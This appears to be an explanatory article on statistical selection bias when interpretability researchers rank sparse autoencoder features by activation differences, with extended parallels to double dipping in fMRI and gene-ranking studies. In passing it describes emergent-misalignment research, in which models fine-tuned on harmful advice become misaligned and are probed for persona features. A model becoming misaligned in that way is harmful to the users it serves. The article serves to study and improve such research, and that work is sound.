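# Selection bias when interpretability features are chosen by their activation differences

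## How features are ranked by activation difference, and the two errors this invites

Selection bias arises when a researcher chooses a quantity for its value in a dataset and then uses the same data to estimate or test it. It affects a common procedure in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. To explain a behaviour of a language model, researchers compare thousands of internal measurements with and without the behaviour, then study the few that differ most. Some of these will differ only by chance, and others will have a real difference that is smaller than the measured one. Neuroscientists met both problems earlier, when they selected small pieces of brain tissue by their response to two kinds of stimulus, and several of their remedies could be tried on language models.

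### From activations to a ranked list

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual positions in that list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

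Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual form. Call the model's activations on one token x. The encoder half of the SAE multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant, keeps the K largest results and sets all others to zero, along with any negative ones. This leaves M numbers, z₁ to z_M, nearly all of them zero. The decoder half then rebuilds x approximately:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

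Here b is a constant and each d is a direction in the space of the model's activations. Training adjusts the matrices, constants and directions until the squared error of the reconstruction is small. An older version has no fixed K and instead uses a penalty on the sum of the z's to keep most of them at zero. A feature, called a "latent" in some papers, is one entry of this dictionary, and its activation on a token is the corresponding z. One SAE for the open model Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, of which at most 64 are active on any token.

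A contrast is a comparison of activation between two conditions. The conditions can be two kinds of text that one model reads, or two versions of a model that read the same text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked with two versions. They fine-tuned (trained further) several open models on subtly harmful advice, fine-tuned reference copies on sound advice from the same field, and looked for the features that the harmful training had strengthened or weakened. Their recipe is typical:

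1. Run both versions on the same 44 prompts and pass the activations at one layer through the SAE.
2. Pool each feature's activation by averaging it over the tokens of a prompt, then average over the prompts.
3. Subtract the reference model's average from the other model's average.
4. Sort the features by this difference and keep the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases.
5. Read a short verbal explanation of each feature on the two lists, and pick out those that seem to bear on the behaviour.

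The dictionaries held between 131,000 and 262,000 features, and about 30 candidates per model survived the last step.

The details of the ranking vary between studies. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the top 1,000 of 2.1 million features. Vetter and colleagues adopted this study's method. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues looked for features of reasoning. They took each feature's maximum over tokens instead of its mean, and ranked by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the conditions. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, a replication on smaller models, reversed the order of the steps by subtracting the models' own average activations before projecting the result onto the SAE's features.

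Ranking features by activation difference is attractive because it takes less work than testing them directly. A direct test of what a feature does requires changing its activation, sampling many answers from the altered model and grading them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain that this is impractical for every feature, so they and their colleagues had used the activation difference to decide which ones to test. For that purpose, the ranking only needs to be better than picking at random. Researchers make an error when they treat a high rank as a finding in itself, or when they report the difference used to select a feature as a measurement.

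Reading the explanations does not protect against this. To write one, a person or another language model compares texts on which the feature's activation is high with texts on which it is low, and names what the first group has in common. Those texts usually come from a general collection unrelated to the contrast, so a feature that entered the list by luck will have an explanation as readable as any other. If the researcher then keeps only the features whose explanations fit the behaviour, the list will look convincing whether or not the differences were real. An irrelevant explanation is also weak evidence that a difference was not real. Vetter and colleagues judged most of their top-ranked features to be unrelated to alignment, assigning them to categories such as conversation structure or the detection of particular tokens, but fine-tuning may well have changed those features too.

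### The same step in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygenation that follow the activity of nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue typically about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres. A single image has roughly 100,000 voxels (Lindquist, 2008, *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*), and each session yields between 100 and 2,000 images. The standard analysis treats each voxel separately. It estimates the voxel's response to each condition, takes the difference, and divides it by the uncertainty of that difference to get a t-statistic. Voxels whose t-statistic passes a threshold appear in colour on the brain maps seen in journals and newspapers.

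One common contrast compares English sentences with strings of non-words. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) scores each voxel's selectivity for language as the difference between its activations in these two conditions, the same subtraction that Vetter and colleagues performed on features. Researchers also use contrasts to define a region of interest (ROI), a set of voxels for closer analysis. In *A scene with an invisible wall*, a study of how people represent places, the regions consisted of the top 100 voxels, within anatomical limits, in a contrast of scenes with objects. The researchers chose those voxels using data from separate scanning runs, before the main analysis. Interpretability studies have not always separated the data used for selection from the data used for analysis.

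Some papers explicitly borrow their selection method from neuroscience. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a set of stories that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in thinking about other minds. Ten stories involve a person's false belief and ten involve an outdated photograph, and the researchers used the contrast between the two sets to select 1% of the models' internal units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also follows the brain-imaging procedure closely, computing a t-statistic for each unit between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and keeping the top 1%. Both papers select the model's own units rather than SAE features, but the statistical problem is the same because there are many candidates and a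 limited number of stimuli, and the selection rule favors candidates whose differences happen to look large.

### What an observed difference is made of

Take an SAE with 32,768 features, the size of one that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, analysed for the small language model Pythia-70M. A researcher collects 200 prompts on which a model shows some behaviour, for instance agreeing with a user's mistaken claim, and 200 on which it does not. Pooling over tokens leaves one activation per feature per prompt. For each feature the researcher subtracts the mean of the 200 prompts without the behaviour from the mean of the 200 with it. The result has two parts:

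observed difference = true difference + noise

The true difference is the one we would measure with an unlimited supply of prompts of the same two kinds. The measured difference is noisy because the 400 prompts are only a sample, and another 400 would have produced different means. For example, a feature for Spanish place names will show a difference if three prompts about Seville happen to fall on one side. In a scanner, noise also comes from the instrument and from the body of the person inside it. A language model lacks those sources of noise, since the same prompt gives practically the same activations every time, but the sampling noise remains.

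The standard error of the observed difference is the standard deviation it would have if the researcher repeated the study many times with fresh prompts. For two independent groups of 200 prompts, it is √(s₁²/200 + s₂²/200), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the feature's pooled activation in the two groups. If both standard deviations equal s, the standard error is 0.1s.

A p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one measured, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. When the noise is normally distributed, p falls below 0.05 once the observed difference exceeds about two standard errors, or 0.2s in the example. A feature that passes this threshold even though its true difference is zero is a false positive. Statistical power is the probability that a feature with a true difference of a given size passes. For a true difference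 of 0.2s, the power is only about one half, because noise is as likely to push the observed value below the threshold as above it.

### Declaring a difference where there is none

A 5% risk of a false positive is tolerable for a single feature that someone had reason to suspect beforehand. With 32,768 features the same rule produces, on average,

32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,640

false positives when no feature differs at all. About 820 of them will show higher activation with the behaviour and about 820 lower. A researcher who divides each difference by its standard error, sorts, and keeps the top 200 will then have a list on which every entry has a p-value below 0.05, and every entry is noise. Sorting never returns an empty list.

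The average of 1,640 holds even if the features are correlated, though correlation makes the number in any single study vary more. It depends on every feature having a 5% chance of passing, and a feature that is inactive on all 400 prompts has no chance. Such features are common. In the models of Vetter and colleagues, only 7% to 27% of features showed any shift on the 44 prompts. If the same share of the 32,768 features were active, the expected number of false positives would drop to between 115 and 440. That is still enough to fill most or all of a list of the usual length, and 400 prompts would probably activate more features than 44 did.

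Statisticians measure the risk of false positives across a family of tests in two ways. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For 100 independent tests at the 5% level, with no true differences, it is 99.4%, and for 32,768 it is almost exactly 100%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the items declared discoveries. If 300 of the 32,768 features truly differ, each by 0.2s, testing at p below 0.05 finds about 150 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining features, or about 1,620. Roughly nine in ten of the discoveries are then false.

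Keeping the FWER low lets a researcher trust every feature on the list, while keeping the FDR low allows a known proportion of errors in exchange for a longer list. As Lindquist notes, a procedure that controls the FWER also controls the FDR, and the two are equal when there are no true differences. Stricter control reduces power. *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI* points out that the conservative thresholds usual in brain imaging sharply reduce the chance of detecting real activation.

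### Overstating a difference that exists

The second error is overestimating the size of the differences, which can happen even if every feature on the list truly differs. Suppose a feature has a true difference of 0.15s and the threshold is 0.2s. The feature appears on the list only when noise adds at least 0.05s to its measured difference, so its reported difference is always too large. Ranking has the same effect without a threshold, because features move up the list when noise increases their measured differences and down when noise reduces them.

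The name for this tendency, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies earned poor returns year after year on U.S. offshore leases they had won at auction. The oil under a tract was worth about the same to every company, but none knew how much there was, so each bid on its own estimate. Even if the estimates were right on average, the highest bid tended to come from the company that had overestimated most. More bidders made the problem worse, because the highest of many estimates is further from the truth than the highest of a few.

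Geneticists later adopted the term "winner's curse" for studies that scan the genome for variants linked to a disease, where the first report of an association often gives a larger effect than later studies find. SAE features fit the same pattern, except that each feature has its own true difference, whereas the companies in the auction were all estimating the value of the same tract. A feature can therefore rank at the top because its true difference is large, because noise inflated its observed difference, or both. The observed difference alone does not distinguish these cases.

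Raising the threshold reduces false positives but does not remove the exaggeration. If the researcher doubles the threshold from 0.2s to 0.4s, very few features without a true difference will pass. But a feature with a true difference of 0.15s now needs at least 0.25s of favourable noise to pass, up from 0.05s. It will rarely pass, and when it does, its measured difference will be more than two and a half times its true difference.

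## How far a top-ranked difference overstates the true one

If the noise in each difference is normally distributed, a researcher can calculate the size of the exaggeration. Averaging over hundreds of prompts makes the noise roughly normal for many SAE features, but features active on only a few prompts have heavier-tailed noise, which produces larger extremes. The calculation is simplest when every difference is measured in standard errors. In the example with 200 prompts per condition, one standard error is 0.1s, so a difference of 0.4s is 4 standard errors.

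### The largest of 32,768 chance differences

Suppose that no feature truly differs. The 32,768 differences are then draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A short argument limits how large the top one can be on average. Let M be the largest of m such values X₁, …, X_m, and let δ be any positive number. Then

e^(δM) ≤ e^(δX₁) + … + e^(δX_m)

because e^(δM) is itself one of the terms on the right and the others are positive. For a standard normal X, the average of e^(δX) is e^(δ²/2), so the right-hand side averages m·e^(δ²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, and it follows (by Jensen's inequality) that e raised to δ times the average of M is no larger than the average of e^(δM). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

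average of M ≤ (ln m)/δ + δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln m), where it equals √(2 ln m). This proof appears in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025). It does not require the values to be independent, so the limit also holds for correlated features.

For 32,768 features, the limit √(2 ln m) is 4.56, but the actual average maximum is noticeably lower. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using √(2 ln m) as an estimate unless m is enormous. It gives 4.29 for 10,000 independent values, where the exact average is 3.85, and 5.26 for a million, where the exact average is 4.86. They instead recommend the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.56/m, which is 4.14 for 32,768 features. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard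 deviation, and probability density function*, (0.2069 ln ln m + 0.942)⁴, also gives 4.14, and a companion formula puts the standard deviation of the maximum at about 0.29.

In the running example, the top feature will show a difference of about 0.41s even if no feature truly differs. Tested alone, it would have a p-value of about 0.00003. If the researcher ranks by absolute size, which counts decreases too, the expected maximum rises to about 0.43s. Differences further down the list are inflated too. The 200 largest increases average 0.28s, and the smallest of them is about 0.25s.

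Two properties of real SAEs lower these values a little. Features that respond to similar text have positively correlated noise, and positive correlation can only reduce the expected maximum. According to *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), independent values are the worst case when m is large. Inactive features reduce the number of candidates. If only 7% to 27% of the 32,768 features were active, as in the models of Vetter and colleagues, the expected maximum would still be 3.5 to 3.8 standard errors.

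### Real differences that pass a threshold

Now take a feature whose true difference is t standard errors, and suppose the researcher reports it only if the observed difference exceeds a threshold c. The observed values follow a normal curve centred on t, and the threshold removes everything to the left of c. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point. The feature passes with probability 1 − Φ(c − t), which is its power, and the average observed difference among the occasions on which it passes is

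t + φ(c − t) / (1 − Φ(c − t))

The second term is the inflation, which is the average noise among the differences that pass the cutoff. To pass, a difference must have noise u greater than c − t. The area under uφ(u) to the right of that point is φ(c − t), and dividing it by the probability of passing gives the average. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, credit Garner with deriving the truncated distribution for genetic studies.

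With a threshold of c = 4, a feature with a true difference of 2 standard errors passes only if noise raises it by at least 2. When it passes, its average measured difference is 2 + 0.054/0.023, or about 4.4, which is more than twice the true difference. A feature with a true difference of 5 passes unless noise lowers it by more than 1, and its average when it passes is 5 + 0.242/0.841, or about 5.3. In the running example, the researcher would on average report a true difference of 0.2s as 0.44s and one of 0.5s as 0.53s. The table, also in standard errors, covers other true differences and a threshold of 2, which is close to the usual 5% level.

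| True difference | Passes c = 2 | Average reported, c = 2 | Passes c = 4 | Average reported, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.3 | 16% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.1 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 84% | 5.3 |

At the stricter threshold, true differences from 1 to 4 all produce reported differences that average between 4.3 and 4.8. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of the true difference from a reported value just above the threshold.

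Among 32,768 features with no true difference, raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cuts the expected number of chance increases from about 745 to about one, but it also raises the average reported difference for features with a true difference of 2 from 2.8 to 4.4. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that for any true difference, the inflation grows with the threshold and the standard error, and shrinks as the true difference grows. Their proof covers selection on absolute size, where a feature can also pass in the wrong direction. Benjamini and Meir (2018), in *Selective correlations*, point out that in brain imaging, even flawless control of false positives does not remove the bias, and more conservative control increases it.

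A weak feature is unlikely to pass a threshold of 4, but many will pass if there are enough of them. If 1,000 features have a true difference of 2 and ten have a true difference of 5, about 23 of the weak features and eight of the strong ones will pass. Nearly three quarters of the real differences on the list will then look more than twice their true size.

Confidence intervals also fail for features selected because their measured differences are large. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If a feature with a true difference of 2 standard errors passes a threshold of 4, the lower end of its interval is at least 2.04, so the interval never contains the true value. With the usual threshold of 1.96, van Zwet and Cator show that the interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time whenever power is 50% or lower.

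### Low power and the size of the exaggeration

Studies with low power exaggerate the effects they detect. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) traces this observation to Lane and Dunlap in 1978 and Hedges in 1984, and Yarkoni later applied it to brain-imaging studies with few participants. Gelman and Carlin coined the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true size. For a given threshold, the ratio depends only on the true difference measured in standard errors, and therefore only on power.

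*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of 13% in a collection of randomized medical trials. At that power, a result significant at the 5% level overstates the effect 2.9-fold on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts an example from Gelman and Carlin with a power of 6%, where the exaggeration is 9.7-fold and 24% of significant results have the wrong sign. With 200 prompts per condition, a feature with a true difference of about 0.025s would have that same power. If such a feature were slightly more active with the behaviour, about a quarter of its significant results would show it as less active.

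An inflated difference also leads researchers to plan replications with too few prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.44s at the 5% level with 80% power takes about 80 prompts per condition. If the true difference is 0.2s, the replication needs about 390 per condition, and with 80 it will detect the difference only about one time in four. The researcher may then conclude that the feature was a false positive, when its difference was real but smaller than reported. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes the same problem in drug development, where an exaggerated early result leads to a confirmatory trial with too few patients.

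### Why the order of the top features is unstable

Noise changes the ranks of features as well as their apparent sizes. Suppose two features have true differences of 5 and 4 standard errors and independent noise. The gap between their observed differences has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the weaker feature will rank higher in 24% of studies. If the true gap is only 0.2, the order will be wrong 44% of the time. Positively correlated noise makes reversals less common because it tends to move both observed differences in the same direction. But many features in a list of 200 have similar differences, as do many just below the cut.

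The clearest demonstrations come from genetics, where researchers rank thousands of genes by their association with a disease. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues studied why published lists of genes that predict survival had almost no genes in common. They used the data behind one well-known list of 70 genes, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes after filtering. They repeatedly chose 77 of the patients, ranked the genes by correlation with survival, and compared the top 70. Any two groups shared at least 58 patients, but their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers drew patients with replacement to imitate independent groups, the overlap dropped to 12.2 genes.

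These lists differed because many genes had real associations with survival of similar strength. With the false discovery rate held at 10%, 1,234 genes were related to survival. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, each with noise of about 0.1, so noise could easily change the ranks of many genes. Seven other sets of 70, one of them from ranks 701 to 770, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did. If SAE features behave similarly, two studies of the same behaviour could publish lists with almost no overlap and both be right that their features differ in activation, but neither would have good reason to treat its top features as the most important.

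Larger samples improve rankings only slowly. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples and found that gene lists derived independently from 600 samples each overlapped by only 16.56% on average. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, explain why the improvement is slow. When the true values have a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the number of top places a study can get right with high probability grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of observations. Doubling the number of correct places therefore takes about 16 times as much data.

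Hall and Miller illustrate this with 62 samples of colon tissue and 2,000 genes. In simulations based on these data, studies of the original size identified the top gene 25% of the time, and studies with 250 samples identified it 49% of the time. They identified the exact set of the top four genes 2% and 19% of the time, respectively. Reducing the number of genes to 1,000 or 500 left the second of these rates almost unchanged. The top few ranks are usually more reliable than the rest because extreme true values tend to be further apart. If the true differences are heavy-tailed, with a few much larger than the others, more of the ranking will be correct.

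The bootstrap, which draws prompts with replacement from the original 400 and ranks the features again, will probably understate how unstable the ranking is. Each new ranking starts from the observed differences, which already include the luck that put some features at the top. In *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), Hall and Miller show that the standard bootstrap understates the uncertainty of ranks. From data on 6,319 genes with only 30 observations, they also concluded that the top gene would probably fall outside the top twenty in a repeat of the experiment.

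### Why noisy features fill the top of the list

So far every feature has had the same standard error. In practice, a feature that activates strongly on a few prompts and not at all on the others has a much larger standard error, relative to its average activation, than a feature that is moderately active on all of them. Suppose that one feature in ten has a standard error of 0.2, the rest have 0.1, and none has a true difference. If the researcher keeps the 200 largest increases in raw activation, about 180 of them will come from the noisy tenth, because a difference of 0.32, roughly the cutoff, is only 1.6 standard errors for a noisy feature but 3.2 for the others.

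Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, describe both this effect and its opposite for rankings in general. Dividing each difference by its standard error, or ranking by p-value, gives every feature without a true difference the same chance of reaching the top. Among features that do differ, however, it favours those with precise estimates. A true difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 will rank above a true difference of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) reports that ranking by estimates shrunk towards zero reduces this second distortion, but Henderson and Newton find that some of it remains.

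In the interpretability studies described earlier, Vetter and colleagues ranked features by the raw difference in average activation, which favours noisy features. Ma and colleagues used Cohen's d, which favours precise ones because it gives the same order as the t-statistic when the two conditions have equal numbers of prompts. Features that are active on few prompts resemble rare genetic variants. *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* reports that the exaggeration is larger for rarer variants, because fewer people carry them and the estimates are less precise.

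### More prompts and more features

Adding independent prompts reduces the bias. Quadrupling them to 800 per condition halves the standard error to 0.05s and lowers the largest chance difference among 32,768 features from 0.41s to 0.21s. A true difference of 0.2s goes from 2 standard errors to 4. At a threshold of 4 standard errors, the power to detect it rises from 2.3% to 50%, and the average reported difference falls from 0.44s to 0.24s. The bias never fully disappears, as Benjamini and Meir point out, but it soon becomes negligible for a true difference well above the threshold.

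The bias grows slowly as features are added. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched 2.1 million features, 64 times as many as in the running example, yet the expected maximum of pure noise rises only from 4.1 to 5.0 standard errors. About 46% more prompts would bring that maximum back to its earlier size in activation units. With the larger dictionary, the researcher also has to raise the threshold c from 4.0 to 4.9 to let through one chance increase on average. A feature with a true difference of 2 standard errors that passes will then show an average difference of 5.2 instead of 4.4.

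## What selecting and testing on the same data did to brain-imaging results

After ranking voxels or features, researchers usually study the top ones further, for instance by plotting how strongly they respond as a group in each condition or by training a classifier on them. If both steps use the same data, the noise that raised an item's rank is still present and can distort results that seem to have little to do with the ranking. Two papers from 2009 argued that this had happened in much of the brain-imaging literature. Other researchers replied that the distortion was smaller or had a different cause.

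### What makes an analysis circular

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. Selection is a common cause. Double dipping means selecting voxels and then analysing them on the same data. Using data twice makes an analysis circular only when the selection and the result would be statistically dependent under the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no true effect. For example, a researcher who picks voxels by their anatomical position can measure them on any data, because position does not depend on the noise.

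To find out how common the error was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI study that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis. Another 14% may have contained one, but gave too little detail to tell. The 42% figure is not the share of papers with false conclusions, because a paper counted even if its main claim did not depend on the circular result, and the researchers could not measure the size of each distortion. Readers also cannot check the individual judgements, because Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not list which studies they counted, as the magazine Discover pointed out.

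### Decoding from random numbers

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a real experiment to show how large the distortion can be. People in a scanner viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The question was whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the visual system, revealed the category of the object and the task the person was doing. The analysis had three steps:

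1. Using all the data, keep every voxel that differs between any two conditions at p below 0.001.
2. Divide the scanning runs into odd and even ones, and compute the average pattern of activity for each condition in each half.
3. For each pair of conditions, label a pattern from the even runs with the condition whose odd-run pattern it resembles more.

The procedure identified both the category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It was equally accurate when the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers.

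Splitting the runs did not prevent the bias, because step 1 had already used both halves and so favoured voxels whose noise happened to go in the same direction in each. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding dropped to about 75% and remained significant. The original task finding was therefore an artefact, and the category finding was real but exaggerated, although both had shown accuracies above 90%.

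The same could happen with SAE features. In the earlier example, with 400 prompts, 32,768 features and no true differences, the 200 largest increases average 0.28s. An analyst could then score each prompt by its average activation over these 200 features. If the features are independent and equally variable, averaging shrinks the spread of scores within each condition to s/√200, or about 0.07s, but leaves the difference between the conditions at 0.28s. The two groups are then about four standard deviations apart, and a cutoff midway between them classifies about 98% of the prompts correctly. On new prompts, the same cutoff would be right half the time. Correlated features would separate the groups less, because their noise does not average out as well.

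Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, solves the problem only if researchers repeat the selection each time without the test part. *Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory*, an imaging study with 17 participants, did this by defining each person's regions from the scans of the other 16.

### A false difference inside a real region

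Selection can also create a false result in a region that is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels under four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to A and B, and not at all to C or D. They located the block with the contrast A minus D, using a threshold that held the familywise error rate at 5%, then averaged the selected voxels and tested whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test at the 5% level would have given about five false positives in 100 runs, but this one gave 20. At the 1% level, it gave nine instead of about one.

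The threshold had worked as intended, and the selected region roughly matched the active block. But at the region's edges, voxels were more likely to pass the threshold if noise had raised their response to A, while noise in their response to B made no difference. The region's average therefore overstated the response to A. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by selecting features that are more active on flattering answers than on neutral ones, then using the same flattering answers to test whether those features respond more to flattery than to deception.

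Sorting items into groups has a similar effect. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 channels random responses to seven conditions and assigned each channel to whichever of seven response curves it resembled most. Each group's average then showed a strong and highly significant preference for one condition.

The distortion is usually smaller when the selected voxels must form one connected region, because this requirement limits how closely the selection can follow the noise. SAE features have no comparable spatial arrangement, so a list of top features is more like the scattered voxels in the decoding example, where the distortion was much larger.

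### Why orthogonal contrasts are not enough

Researchers often try to avoid circularity by selecting with one contrast and testing another that looks unrelated. With two conditions, they might select voxels by their overall response, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. These contrasts are orthogonal, which means that multiplying their weights pairwise, (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives products that add up to zero. But orthogonal weights do not guarantee independent results. If the noise in the two condition averages is independent, then

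covariance of (A + B) and (A − B) = variance of A − variance of B

This is zero only when both averages are equally precise. Suppose 300 prompts show a behaviour (condition A) and 100 do not (condition B). The average for B is noisier, so a high A + B is more likely to come from upward noise in B than in A, and the feature's measured A − B will tend to be too low. If all 32,768 features had the same true activation in both conditions and the researcher kept the top 1% by A + B, their measured A − B would average −0.15s, or 1.3 standard errors below zero. Real features differ widely in average activation, which reduces the bias because noise then has less influence on which features the researcher selects.

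Kriegeskorte and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating 200,000 series of pure noise and selecting the top 1% by A + B. The test of A − B was unbiased with equal numbers of observations and independent noise, but it was biased when the numbers were unequal or when noise carried over from one time point to the next.

Selecting features by their average activation over all 400 prompts, regardless of condition, removes the effect of unequal prompt numbers if each feature is equally variable in both conditions. Each condition counts in proportion to its number of prompts, which exactly offsets the difference in precision. The selection average and the difference between conditions then have zero covariance, but this guarantees independence only if the noise is normal, and the activations of many SAE features are far from normal.

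### Correlations that looked too high

The other 2009 paper, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* by Vul, Harris and colleagues, first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It examined studies that relate brain activity to differences between people. In these studies, each participant has one score, such as a questionnaire result, and one activation for every voxel. The researcher correlates the scores with each voxel's activation across participants. Some of the published correlations were remarkably strong. In a study of 13 people, distress at social rejection had a correlation of 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and one brain area's response to angry speech.

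Vul and colleagues doubted these values because neither quantity can be measured that well. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, here on different occasions. According to classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Drawing on earlier studies, Vul and colleagues (2009) used optimistic reliability estimates of 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for voxel activation. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between the two would give an expected measured correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher.

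When asked how they had calculated the correlations, researchers provided details for 53 of the articles. In 28 of these studies, they had correlated each voxel's activity with the personal score, selected the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data. These 28 studies produced the great majority of the implausibly high values.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on random data. They generated scores for ten participants and activity in 10,000 voxels, kept the voxels whose activity correlated positively with the scores at p below 0.01, and averaged them. With ten participants, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.7 to pass, and roughly 100 will do so by chance. Averaging these voxels cancels most of the noise unrelated to the scores, which leaves a correlation close to 1 even though the data are random. A scatter plot looks convincing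 and shows no outliers.

Circularity can also make an effect look specific to one group. A study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another area, the correlations were −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. But the researchers had chosen the first area for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same pattern. Comparing two language models on features selected for their activation differences in only one of them carries a similar risk.

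### The replies

Critics generally accepted that selection had inflated the correlations, but disputed how much this mattered. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that a whole-brain regression validly tests each voxel once, and that plotting the result afterwards only describes it. They also disputed the reliability ceiling and estimated the bias at about 0.12, which would leave most of the correlations substantial. In *The Psychologist*, critics reported that Vul and colleagues had left out about 50 correlations, most of which weakened their case. Vul and colleagues attributed omissions in an early version of their graph to clerical errors and corrected them.

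Comparing circular with independent correlations in published work probably understates the bias, because the published independent correlations are likely to be too high as well. Vul and colleagues note that journals favour significant results, and that with such small samples a correlation much below 0.5 would often not be significant.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, distinguished where an effect exists from how large it is. A map that controls the familywise error rate remains a valid guide to where effects exist, even if the researcher then reports inflated correlations. Vul and colleagues accepted the principle but doubted that all the studies had applied their corrections properly. Many relied on finding at least ten neighbouring voxels with p below 0.005. When Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise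 with the settings of one such study, a cluster of that size appeared in nearly every run.

Nichols and Poline also objected that the ceiling applies to the correlation in the whole population, which a sample can exceed by chance. By their rough formula, a correlation of 0.9 among 25 participants is consistent with a true value of 0.7. That formula overstates how much such high correlations vary by chance. By a more accurate calculation, using Fisher's transformation, a voxel chosen in advance with a true correlation of 0.7 has only two or three chances in a thousand of reaching 0.9. But if thousands of voxels had that true correlation, some would reach 0.9, and a researcher who reported the highest values would report those. The published values are therefore possible despite the ceiling, but the ceiling does suggest that selection contributed to many of them.

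Poldrack and Mumford reanalysed a published dataset and found correlations above 0.8 even in regions chosen independently of the data. They concluded that such values are not implausible. A high sample correlation can therefore occur without selecting and testing on the same data, but the true correlation may have been lower, because chance can also raise an independent estimate.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, thought the inflation might be even worse than Vul and colleagues suggested, but attributed it to low statistical power. Suppose a researcher defines ten regions by anatomy, and activity in each has a true correlation of 0.4 with a personality trait. With 20 participants and a threshold of p below 0.005, the power is 13%, so on average only 1.3 of the ten regions will pass. A correlation must reach 0.6 to pass, and those that do average 0.69. The inflation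 is large even though the researcher chose the regions without looking at the data. Yarkoni also cites two studies in which one research group examined the same relationship. The first, with 14 participants, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and the second, with 53, found −0.28.

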